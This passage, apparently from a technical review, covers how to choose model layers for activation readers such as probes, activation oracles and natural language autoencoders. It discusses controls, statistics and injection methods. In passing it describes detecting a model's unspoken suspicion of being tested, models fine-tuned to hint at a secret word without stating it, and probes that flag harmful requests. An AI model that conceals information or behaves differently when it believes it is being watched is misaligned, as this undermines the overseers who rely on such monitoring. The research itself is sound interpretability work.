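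The original activation oracles are especially at risk of relying on nearby words, because about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples involve identifying words before or after a given position. Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which nearby words would not help. They wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, leaving out necessary information from one version in each pair. The incomplete versions visibly confused Qwen3-32B. They then inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning about both versions. They gave the oracle the activations at those words and asked whether the model was missing information.

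The oracle classified the complete puzzles as missing information in 59% of 54 cases, and the incomplete puzzles with identical words in 57%. It gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It was apparently responding to the words rather than to the model's confusion.

They also changed an earlier part of the model's reasoning so that it would abandon its approach for a different reason, while keeping the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but all eight answers restated a word that appeared just before those tokens. So changing the context isn't always a sufficient control, because attention can carry earlier words into the activation, where the oracle may find them. A stronger test would be to ask the oracle about something that can't be determined from the whole prompt,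 such as a motive that the model acquired in training.

Jakkli and colleagues ran these tests at one depth, so the results don't show whether text inversion is worse in early or late layers. To find out, someone would have to repeat the tests at each layer with an oracle trained on that layer.

The reader's own knowledge is a related confound. The conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends repeating every test with no activation. In one of its experiments, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own pretraining. Such knowledge adds the same amount to the score at every layer, which makes the layers look more alike. Suppose a reader can answer half the questions without an activation. If one layer lets it answer 40% of the rest and another 20%, the total scores are 70% and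 60%, so the first layer's score is only a sixth higher even though it adds twice as many correct answers.

This probably accounts for part of the mild difference between layers in the verbalizer study. After the activations were removed, a reader already trained to answer questions still did much better than an untrained model on classification, apparently because it had learned what answers to expect. It did much worse than the full system on factual questions and summaries. Comparing layers on only those two tasks would therefore be more informative than comparing overall scores.

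In the first stage of its training, that reader also learns to reconstruct the input text from an activation. This is the right skill for finding out what a short text was about, and layer 27 is a reasonable choice for that purpose in a model like Qwen3-4B. But the result is weak evidence about which layer to read if you want to know what the model has inferred from the text.

AObench does better because one of its tests gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts, and the others are meant to resist text inversion. But in one run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model that received the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider that run too uncertain to count as strong evidence. Until someone repeats it, part of layer 22's advantage could come from text being easier to recover there.

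Text inversion is least of a concern in the NLA audit, because a request for an omelette recipe contains nothing about reward models or Oxford. Those terms could have come from the NLA's own weights, which came from the target model. But if the later-layer NLAs also started from those weights, they had the same information available, so the weights can't explain why only the midpoint NLA used the terms.

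A careful comparison would run three controls at every layer: one with no activation, one with only the text, and one with the same tokens in a changed context. The best layer is the one whose score exceeds the control scores by the most, which may not be the one with the highest raw score.

### Depths for different purposes

The table gives the depths the evidence supports for each kind of information. A dash means that the studies covered so far do not compare depths for that kind of information, even if someone has read it successfully at one layer. Most rows are based on a single model or model family, so the ranges are starting points for tests on the model you want to read.

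| Information sought | Depth supported | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form of a word | First layers | Linear probes (Li and Subramani) | Probes may memorise words |
| Inflection of a word | Any | Linear probes (Li and Subramani) | Says little about choosing a layer |
| A word assembled from its pieces | From about 9–22% in Llama-2-7B | Swapped components (Busigin and Pinter) | Later in models with learned position vectors |
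| Overall meaning of a text | 25–75%, often near the middle | Embedding tasks (Skean and colleagues; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | Some tasks compare raw vectors |
| Words the model has in mind but doesn't write | 38–92% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Upper limit may reflect the lens |
| Topic and facts of a short text | About 75% in Qwen3-4B | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Six layers tested; rewards text recovery |
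| Answers to varied questions about an activation | About 62% in Qwen3-8B | Oracles (Bauer and colleagues) | Small gain; average over unlike tasks |
| General concept behind trained habits | Just before 50% in a Haiku 3.5 variant | NLAs (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | One concept in one model |
| The individual trained habits | Just before 50% and about 67% in the same variant | SAE and NLAs (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | No count of habits found at each depth |
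| Unspoken suspicion of being tested | — | An NLA at about 67% in Claude Opus 4.6 | No comparison with other depths |
| Why the model is about to change its approach | — | An oracle at 50% in Qwen3-32B (Jakkli and colleagues) | Correct answers mostly restated nearby words |
| The next token | Last few layers | Logit and Jacobian lenses | The output probabilities already give it |

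## Running a layer sweep and choosing from it

A layer sweep means training the same kind of reader at every layer and comparing the results. It is the most direct way to find a good layer for one property in one model. It is practical only when each reader takes little compute, so the readers are usually linear probes. Training a verbalizer for every layer of a large model would take tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Choosing a layer from the results is harder than training the probes, because with 28 layers to choose from, one may look good by luck, and the best layer on one set of prompts may not be the best on another.

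### Recording and preparing the activations

One forward pass per prompt is enough for the whole sweep. For *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), the researchers recorded every layer at every token, saved the results in half precision (2 bytes per number), and used the same files for every detector they compared. The disk space required is the number of tokens times the number of layers, the width and the bytes per number. For 100,000 tokens of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this is

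$$100{,}000 \times 28 \times 3{,}584 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 20 \text{ GB}$$

A probe that reads one vector per prompt needs far less storage. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each of 450 prompts, and storing those averages for all 28 layers would take about 90 MB at the same precision. It makes sense to keep every layer but discard the token positions the probe won't use.

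A good first sweep covers a coarse grid, such as the embedding and every fourth layer after it. This shows the rough shape of the curve, and when all the prompts end in the same token, an above-chance score at that token's embedding can expose a mistake early. Filling in the other layers takes little extra compute, and skipping them can mean missing the best one, as may have happened in the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* sweep.

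The activations need standardising separately at each layer, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a few coordinates with huge values from dominating the probe. The means and standard deviations should come from the training prompts alone, so that no information about the test prompts enters the fit.

Standardising also makes the layers more comparable, because of how regularisation works. A logistic-regression probe usually minimises

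$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \mathrm{loss}_i$$

where w is the weight vector and a smaller C pulls the weights harder toward zero. If the activations at a late layer are five times as long as those at an early one, weights a fifth as large give the same scores, and the penalty on them is 25 times smaller. The same C would then regularise the late layer much less. Standardising removes this difference in scale, but layers may still differ in how many directions carry useful signal, so the best C can vary. Tsatsos used C = 1 at every layer, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli kept their software's default. A more careful sweep would try perhaps five values at each layer, spaced by factors of ten.

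Accuracy on the training prompts is useless for comparing layers. With 3,584 weights and 450 prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

### How much the best layer gains from luck

Suppose that no layer contains anything about the property and that each probe guesses on 200 test items, half of them positive. Each accuracy then has a standard error of

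$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. A single probe would average 50%. But the highest of 28 independent scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would average about 57%. Trying five values of C at each layer gives 140 scores to choose from, and the best of 140 independent scores would average about 59%.

Real layers are not independent. Neighbouring activations differ by only one block's output, so probes trained on them tend to get the same items right and wrong. If every pair of layers had the same correlation ρ between their accuracies, the best of 28 would average

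$$50\% + 7.1\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.9, this is about 52%. Each layer's accuracy then has a component shared by all layers and a component of its own, and choosing the best layer inflates the accuracy only through chance variation in the layer's own component. The shared component can still raise or lower the whole curve. In this example it has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a curve at 54% across all 28 layers could still be noise, and the layers would not count as 28 separate confirmations.

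The standard remedy is to train the probes on one part of the data, choose the layer and C on a second (the validation set), and score the chosen probe once on a third (the test set). A layer that won by luck on the validation items has no advantage on the test items, so in the example above its test accuracy would average 50% again.

This corrects the reported score, but a noisy validation set can still lead to a poor choice of layer. When the reasoning-error researchers chose each probe's layer using held-out items from its own training benchmark, they selected layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they used a single set of factual questions instead, accuracy was only 28–46%, and they selected layers 9 to 13. They attribute the shift to noise, because the curve's peak is hard to locate at such low accuracy.

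### A sweep with separate data for the choice

Tsatsos's probes detect harmful requests. The training set, XSTest, pairs safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos sorted its 450 prompts into eight groups, each with its own kind of wording, and held out one group at a time. For each held-out group, the procedure was:

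1. At every layer, fit a simple reader on six of the other seven groups and score it on the seventh. Repeat until each of the seven has served as the validation group.
2. Take the layer with the best average score.
3. Train a logistic-regression probe at that layer on all seven groups and score it on the held-out group.

The simple reader in the first step is the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It takes almost no computation, which matters because a 28-layer model needs 8 × 7 × 28 = 1,568 of these readers. But the best layer for this reader may not be the best one for logistic regression.

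Holding out whole groups prevents a probe from scoring well just because it has seen nearly the same wording in training. Raimondi and Gabbrielli split their questions into six parts with equal shares of each label but did not group them by source or phrasing, so similar questions could appear in both training and test data.

The table shows the layers, numbered from 0, that Tsatsos's procedure chose. The last column gives the results of using the median of those layers every time.

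| Model | Blocks | Layers chosen across the eight rounds | Share of blocks run | AUC, layer chosen each round | AUC, one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 17–19 in seven rounds, 27 in one | 64–71%, and 100% | 0.878 | 0.894 (layer 18) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12–23 | 41–75% | 0.908 | 0.889 (layer 17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27–45 | 58–96% | 0.899 | 0.891 (layer 40) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 in six rounds, 29 and 47 in one each | 69%, 47% and 75% | 0.931 | 0.934 (layer 43) |

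In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, swapping one group of prompts for another moved the chosen layer across more than a third of the network. Yet fixing the layer at the median changed the AUC by less than 0.02 in every model. This is probably because many layers work about equally well, and small differences in the training data determine which one scores highest. The fixed-layer scores may be slightly too high because the median depends on all eight groups, including the one held out.

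Tsatsos also warns that the confidence intervals are too narrow. They are calculated as if the eight rounds were independent, but any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. So Tsatsos relies more on agreement between models and on a second set of prompts than on any single interval.

### Reusing the layer in a later version of the model

Developers often release chat or reasoning models trained further from the same base model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged and at the same layer, to two models trained from that base: the developer's chat model and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which DeepSeek trained on text written by a stronger reasoning model. On XSTest, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. When Tsatsos repeated the test at every layer with the simple reader, the largest loss in AUC was 0.030, at layer 24 of the distilled Llama model.

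This happened even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weight vector, so it ignores movement at right angles to that vector. Tsatsos estimated the expected loss by assuming that the two classes form round clouds of equal size. If d′ is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations, then

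$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation by θ would leave a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87% for 30°. At an AUC of 0.90, losing the other 13% lowers the AUC only to 0.87. The probes on the distilled models did better than this estimate and kept 88–98% of the separation.

Tsatsos's result for chat models agrees with earlier, independent work by Shrivastava and Holtzman, who reported in 2025 that probes often transfer from base to chat models. The result for distilled models comes from one study of four model families. In these families at least, someone who has swept the base model could start by checking the same layer in its successor instead of sweeping again.

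### Plateaus and peaks

A sweep should report accuracy at every layer, with a confidence interval for each. On 200 items, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% interval of about four points either way. Each interval describes only one layer, so to compare two layers, it is better to look at the items on which their probes disagree. Suppose layer 18 scores 90% and layer 15 scores 88%, and their probes disagree on 20 items, with layer 18 right on 12 and layer 15 right on eight. The difference has a standard error of about √20/200, or 2.2 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

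Raimondi and Gabbrielli's curves show how flat a plateau can be. They used 1,128 educational questions, a mix of computer science students' queries and multiple-choice items. Each question was labelled with one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks tasks from recalling a fact to creating something new. Each level had 188 questions, so guessing would score 16.7%. The table gives the first layer, counting from 1, at which a probe reached 90% accuracy.

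| Model | Blocks | First layer at 90% or above | Share of blocks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 11 | 32% |

Accuracy then stayed about the same through the remaining layers, so the highest point on such a curve means very little. The first layer to pass 90% is also imprecise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A curve that stayed just below 90% for several layers could pass it early or late by chance. Gemma's later crossing may therefore exaggerate its difference from the other models.

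The middle of a plateau is usually a better choice than an isolated peak. Suppose layers 13 to 18 all score 84–85% on 200 validation items, while layer 22 scores 86% and its neighbours score 82%. Layer 22 leads the plateau by only two to four items, which could easily be luck. If the best layer shifts slightly on new prompts, or someone makes an off-by-one error, accuracy at layer 22 might drop by four points, while accuracy at layer 15 or 16 would barely change.

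A narrow peak can be real. Wang and colleagues found large differences between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B when they removed features from the residual stream. A peak that recurs on new items is worth taking seriously. If a monitor has to be fast, the early edge of a plateau may be better than the middle. A probe at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B needs only four blocks to run, though it may depend more heavily on the prompt's wording.

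Plateaus can also come from the choice of score. By the formula above, increasing the separation d′ from 3 to 4 raises the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998, so a curve of AUC can look flat while the classes continue to move apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the distances between the average activations of adjacent levels kept growing with depth, and they take this as confirmation from a method that needs no probe. But these were raw distances, and activation vectors also get longer with depth, so the distances could grow without the levels becoming any easier to tell apart.

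### Controls for a sweep

Shuffling the labels shows how much of the best score comes from searching. This means assigning the labels to the prompts at random, repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and C, and recording the final score. After a few hundred repetitions, the real score can be compared with the distribution of shuffled scores. The comparison accounts for the correlation between layers, which is hard to estimate directly. If the prompts come in groups, the labels should be shuffled only within each group. Held-out scores that average above chance after shuffling point to a leak between training and test data. Raimondi and Gabbrielli report no such test, but luck can't explain their score of 90% when chance is 16.7%.

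Testing whether a probe relies on wording requires a classifier trained only on the text. A shuffled-label test can't do this, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and the words. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's text classifier, which weighted each word by how often it occurred in a text and how rare it was across texts, reached 73%. A classifier on sentence embeddings reached 62%. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from characteristic verbs, such as "define" for recall and "design" for creation. The probes' 17-point lead over the word-count classifier is harder to interpret, because that classifier doesn't use word order. The model's first few blocks combine neighbouring tokens, so a probe could recognise phrases even if the model doesn't represent difficulty.

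XSTest leaves less room for this because its safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Tsatsos's best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. A text baseline has the same value at every layer, so it doesn't change which layer scores highest, but it does show whether that layer is worth reading. To rank layers by how much they add to the text, one could join text features to each layer's activation, as Hewitt and colleagues did with the embedding.

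Answer length is an even simpler shortcut than vocabulary. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* excluded two common benchmarks, TriviaQA and HaluEval, because always picking the shorter answer scored 88.8% and 95.9%, where chance was 50%. The probe's layer had earlier been chosen using these benchmarks, which could favour the layer where answer length is easiest to read.

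The last control is to test the probes on data from a different source. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the AUC of Tsatsos's base-model probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts. Thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's.

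The probes' AUCs depend heavily on the harmless prompts in the test set. When Tsatsos replaced those prompts with ordinary requests, such as one for tips on staying healthy, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. A sweep on such easy data could produce a high, flat curve that gives little help in choosing a layer for harder cases.

Independent groups have also found this weakness on new data. *False Sense of Security* (Cheng Wang and colleagues, 2026) had found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, did no better than word-count classifiers, and failed on new kinds of data. Tsatsos reproduced this in part, but the probes kept some advantage over the text. On a different task, the reasoning-error researchers trained a probe on HellaSwag, a benchmark about plausible continuations of events. It picked the right answer 86.4% of the time there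 but averaged only 45.6% on seven other reasoning benchmarks. The layer chosen on HellaSwag was 16, close to the layers chosen on the other benchmarks, so agreement about the layer doesn't guarantee that the probe will generalise.

Tsatsos tested OR-Bench only at the fixed layers, so those results can't show whether the best layer moved. Applying the probes from every layer to OR-Bench and plotting a second curve would show this. If there is time to collect more prompts, a validation set from a second source is better than a larger one from the first. Final testing would then need a third source, because the second was used to choose the layer.

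### Concepts that form over a range of layers

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that the usual search for a best layer captures one moment of a longer process. The activation at layer 15 depends on what earlier layers added, and a single maximum gives no information about how the concept developed. Henry follows the whole curve instead, using pairs of texts that contrast in one concept, such as credible and dubious claims. At each layer, the separation between the two classes A and B is

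$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two classes' average activations, and tr Σ in the denominator is the total variance within a class. Dividing by the spread corrects for the growth in vector length that affects Raimondi and Gabbrielli's raw distances. Henry then divides the network at the low points between peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone.

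Henry tested seven concepts in 35 models, using 250 pairs of texts per concept, and found an average of 2.20 zones per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation for temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12 of 24. When a curve had two peaks, the directions separating the classes at those peaks were quite different, with an average cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. A probe from one peak would probably work poorly at the other. Henry leaves open whether the model has two representations of the concept or one that rotates gradually.

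The argument is a persuasive reason to be careful when interpreting a "best layer". A sweep that reports only "layer 12" omits a second peak at layer 4, and someone studying when a concept first appears should look at where the curve rises rather than at its maximum. The evidence that zones are distinct parts of the network is weaker. Henry's method assigns every layer to some zone, so it will find at least one zone for any concept, and for causation in GPT-2-XL a single zone covers all 48 layers. The separation score also ignores the direction in which each class varies, so a linear probe can perform differently on two layers with the same score.

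It is also unclear whether zones help in choosing a better layer. Henry reports from a companion study that reading the first layer after a zone gave a more precise probe than reading the peak in 341 of 493 comparisons. When depth was controlled for, the number fell to 263, which was not statistically significant. Most of the gain apparently came from reading a deeper layer, whether or not a zone ended there.

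Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the August 2026 version of the paper confirms none of them. The first version had counted one as supported and another, that concepts form in a similar order in different models, as partly supported. Henry measured the similarity in order with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median fell from 0.47 in the first version to 0.05 in the second. It was 0.43 under a different rule for choosing each concept's main zone, so the conclusion depends heavily on that rule.

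The best layer can also move when the dataset changes. In the first version, credibility in GPT-2-XL peaked at layer 29 of 48, and in the revision, after Henry rebuilt the dataset, it peaked at layer 45. One language model had written all the text pairs, so Henry compared them with pairs from 14 different generators in a check on four models. Peaks moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, although broad categories of concept kept their order. A concept's curve can also depend on which token is read, and the sweep used only the final one. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models encode harmfulness at the last token of an instruction but refusal at the last of the tokens that follow it.

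Henry also ran a larger follow-up with 17 concepts and 28 models, and rated three of the seven predictions as partly supported, including the one about order. Henry acknowledges that independent replication would be stronger evidence. The evidence for Raimondi and Gabbrielli's early plateau also comes from one group, though they found it in four models. The closest thing to independent agreement about a location is in Llama-3.1-8B, where Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests and the reasoning-error researchers' probes for correct answers both did best in the middle layers. Because the probes targeted different properties, this is better evidence for starting a sweep near the middle of that model than for choosing any particular layer.

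## Using a reader on a layer it was not trained for

Building a verbalizer for a large model can take hundreds of GPU-hours, so people often try an existing one on layers it was not trained on. Two distances between layers affect how well this works. The first is between the layer the verbalizer was trained on and the layer it is given. The second is between the extraction layer, where the activation comes from, and the injection layer, where the reading model receives it.

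kitft's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has a training layer of 20 and receives each activation in place of a token embedding, before the first block. If someone gives it an activation from layer 12, counting from 0, the gap between training and use is eight layers. The gap between extraction and injection is thirteen blocks.

Training can adjust the reader's weights for the gap between extraction and injection because every training example includes it. The weights have not been adjusted for the gap between the training layer and a new layer, since that gap appears only when someone uses the reader on the new layer.

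### One verbalizer on all 28 layers

The broadest test of a reader away from its training layer is an independent replication posted on an online forum in 2026. The experimenter trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, then fed activations from all 28 layers to its verbalizer without retraining. The 2,000 test texts came from web pages, Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit. For each activation, the verbalizer wrote a description, the reconstructor turned it into a vector, and the experimenter compared this vector with the original activation.

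The test had two baselines. The first used the verbalizer's description of a random vector, which gives the score for a description unrelated to any text. The second, the shuffled baseline, paired the description of one text with the activation of another. A reader that had learned only what activations at a layer generally look like would score the same on matched and shuffled pairs, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the description captures about the particular text.

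All the scores peaked at layer 20. From layer 10 to layer 25, the cosine similarity between reconstruction and original stayed above 0.50 and the FVE stayed positive. The original activation was among the ten closest to the reconstruction, out of 500 from the same layer, more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Every layer beat the random-vector baseline, but layers 0, 1 and 27 did no better than the shuffled baseline.

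The thresholds for cosine similarity and FVE may amount to a single finding. If all vectors have length one, the squared error of a reconstruction is 2 − 2c, where c is its cosine similarity to the original. Always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 1 − ‖m‖², where m is the mean activation. The FVE is therefore positive only when

$$\bar{c} > \frac{1 + \lVert m \rVert^2}{2}$$

where c̄ is the average cosine similarity. The right-hand side is at least 0.5, so a positive FVE on rescaled vectors already implies a cosine similarity above 0.50. The retrieval score is better evidence that the descriptions were specific.

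A reader can work on layers near the one it was trained on because each block only adds to the residual stream. The activation at layer 25 is the activation at layer 20 plus the outputs of the next five blocks. If their sum is orthogonal to the layer 20 vector and half as long, the two activations still have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Near the input, the stream does not yet contain most of the content the verbalizer learned to describe. Near the output, the stream takes on the format of next-token predictions.

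Vector length does not explain the decline, because the curves barely changed when the experimenter rescaled the activations to the median length at layer 20. This control would be uninformative for an NLA that already rescales its inputs, as those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, but the experimenter describes injecting raw vectors. The final normalisation may also have affected the result at layer 27. If that vector was the last entry in the transformers library's list, the normalisation had already changed its direction as well as its length.

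The scores probably understate what the verbalizer can read at other layers. The reconstructor learned to produce layer 20 activations, but the test compared its output with an activation from layer 10 or layer 25. Even a perfect description of a layer 10 activation would score lower, because the reconstructor would turn it into a layer 20 activation. Training a new reconstructor for layer 10 on the same descriptions would show how much of the decline comes from the verbalizer.

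The experimenter concludes that a few verbalizers spaced through the network could cover the whole network with little loss of accuracy. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one forum post about one NLA for one model. A positive FVE means only that the reconstruction is more accurate than guessing the mean, and the test doesn't check whether the descriptions preserve any particular fact.

### Facts that are easier to read from another layer

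*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested particular facts and found that some are easier to read from a layer other than the one the NLA was trained on. The researchers applied their baseline NLA, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, to 20 versions of the model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The NLA described the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and a language model used the description to make three guesses at the word. For six of the secret words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the guesses included the right word more often when the NLA read an early layer than when it read layer 24.

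Text inversion is an unlikely explanation, since the secret comes from fine-tuning, not the prompt. But the researchers report the comparison only for these six words, as examples of the effect. It shows that an early layer can be better for some secrets, but not that it is better on average.

A second experiment controlled where the information entered the network. The researchers built a vector for each of 58 concepts from contrasting passages and added it to the stream at layer 12:

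$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here v is the concept vector scaled to length one, m is the median activation length at that layer, and α sets the strength. They applied this addition at every token of ordinary web documents, ran the remaining blocks and had the NLA describe the result. Its descriptions mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, even though it was trained only on layer 24.

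Growth in the length of the residual-stream vector can explain why a fact is easier to read from an earlier layer even though reconstruction is worse there. As the vector lengthens, an early contribution that later blocks do not change makes up a smaller share of it. If the vector is four times as long at layer 24 as at layer 12, and an NLA rescales its inputs to a common length, that contribution is four times as large in the rescaled layer 12 input as in the layer 24 one.

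The rest of the layer 12 vector is in a less familiar format, which lowers the FVE, but the reader needs only that one component to name the secret word. The effect should be strongest for facts that enter the stream early and that later blocks don't amplify.

The same study found a similar divergence during training. Its NLAs improved on every test for the first 100 training steps. After that, they got worse at naming the technique behind a mathematics answer and at placing a book in its historical period, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the NLAs replace details that help reconstruction little with details that help it more. Descriptions in these runs were limited to 150 tokens, so adding one detail could mean dropping another.

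A curve of FVE by layer is therefore a poor guide to where an existing reader will find a particular fact. A better method is to plant the fact, or find prompts where it is known to hold, and count how often it appears in the descriptions at each layer. The researchers responded by training an NLA that takes many layers as input.

### SAE features and maps between layers

A verbalizer can also describe vectors that never occur as whole activations. Lin and Chanin (2026) found that it gives coherent descriptions of SAE decoder directions, the vectors that an SAE adds together to rebuild an activation. A second forum post reports that a verbalizer trained on layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B also gave coherent descriptions of SAE features from layer 40. This is an easy test because the layers are adjacent, and the post gives no success rate.

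A later experiment in that post used Gemma-3-27B's verbalizer to describe 45 features from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. A linear map, fitted on 1,000 sentences, converted the features from Qwen's layer 20 to Gemma's layer 41. The resulting descriptions were closer to the Qwen verbalizer's descriptions of the same features than to its descriptions of the others, by an average of 0.16 in cosine similarity between text embeddings. Mixing in an average Gemma activation, to make the input more like a normal one, raised this gap to 0.21. Some meanings changed in the process. For example, a feature for food and recipes was described as mushroom preparation.

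*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a map can replace retraining. The researchers trained a pair of small networks for each model to translate its activations into and out of a shared format. They used these networks to translate activations from several other models into the format of Qwen2.5-7B's layer 20, then ran the translated activations through kitft's unmodified NLA. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.820 to 0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen's own activations. The researchers also trained a text classifier to identify behavioural information in descriptions of Qwen activations. It was 95.3% accurate on those descriptions and 84.9% to 94.4% accurate on descriptions of the translated activations.

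The same approach should work between two layers of one model, where the formats start out closer. One runs the model on ordinary text, records both layers at each token, and fits a matrix W and an offset b so that

$$W h_{12} + b \approx h_{20}$$

This needs no labels and little compute. An SAE direction should go through W alone. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, explain why. A decoder direction v represents a change to an activation, and the corresponding change after the map is

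$$\big(W(h + v) + b\big) - \big(W h + b\big) = W v$$

The offset cancels, so adding it to a mapped direction would introduce something unrelated to the feature.

A linear map from layer 12 to layer 20 can discard the information that made layer 12 worth reading. W is fitted only to predict layer 20, so it ignores anything in layer 12 that has no linear relation to layer 20. If later blocks cancel a fact that was present at layer 12, the best-fitting map removes it too, and the verbalizer receives a vector in a familiar format without that fact. Giving the verbalizer the raw layer 12 activation might work better, despite the unfamiliar format.

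An adapter trained on the reader's answers avoids this problem because the training rewards it for keeping whatever helps to answer the questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains its adapters this way and shares one Qwen3-4B reader between models. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the shared reader's overall scores were comparable to those of readers built from Llama and Gemma. Training such an adapter requires questions and answers as well as text, so it is more work than fitting a map, but less than retraining the whole reader.

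### Inserting a mid-depth vector into the first layers

Even when a reader is used on the layer it was trained for, it usually receives the activation at a much shallower layer than the one the activation came from. The early blocks of a language model learned to process token embeddings and the first few additions to them. A vector from layer 20 has a different length and contains directions that those blocks seldom encounter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives such a vector as an embedding, so their training starts with the stage on text summaries.

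Karvonen and colleagues insert activations into their oracles after the second block. At each placeholder token i, they compute

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the activation to be read. The fraction reduces v to length one, and the factor in front makes it as long as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula adds a vector of length 10 in v's direction. Activations from shallow and deep layers therefore arrive at the same strength, and the layer number in the prompt tells the oracle where they came from. The formula also discards v's original length, so the oracle can't use any information carried by length alone. Karvonen and colleagues add v instead of replacing h because replacement made activation lengths grow excessively during training.

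NLAs instead replace the placeholder's embedding before the first block:

$$e' = \alpha \, \frac{h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

The scale α is the same for every activation and much larger than the length of a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting it near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at layer ℓ, measured over a large body of text. They found this rule by training verbalizers at several scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with shuffled ones. The best scale is the one where the two final losses differ most, because the verbalizer is then using the activation most.

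They suspect that a large α lets the vector pass through the early blocks almost unchanged until it reaches blocks that can interpret it. They haven't studied this closely, but it fits how the blocks work. Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so multiplying the inserted vector by 20 doesn't change what the first block adds. Suppose the early blocks together add a vector of length 10 at right angles to the inserted one. The result has a cosine similarity to the inserted vector of 0.45 if that vector has length 5, and 0.995 if it has length 100.

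Fraser-Taliente and colleagues weakly recommend replacing the fixed scale with an affine map (a matrix and an offset) trained along with the verbalizer. This slightly improved performance in informal experiments. The map is trained to improve the verbalizer's output rather than to predict another layer. It can also rotate the activation into directions the early blocks already use, which rescaling cannot do.

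No one has properly compared the two injection methods. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that every oracle they trained on Qwen3-8B with NLA-style injection did significantly worse than those using Karvonen and colleagues' formula. They say they ran no formal ablation, so other settings may have differed between runs. They suggest the stream changes direction sharply at the start of the network and is fairly stable from layer to layer afterwards. A vector added after the second block would then arrive where the stream already has roughly the right format.

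Replacing embeddings can work on Qwen3-8B, despite their result. The baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* follows the original NLA recipe on that model and produces useful descriptions. NLA training usually updates all of the verbalizer's weights, while oracle training updates only small LoRA adapters, which may have less capacity to adapt to an unfamiliar input. An unsuitable α could also cause poor results, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers are quite sensitive to it.

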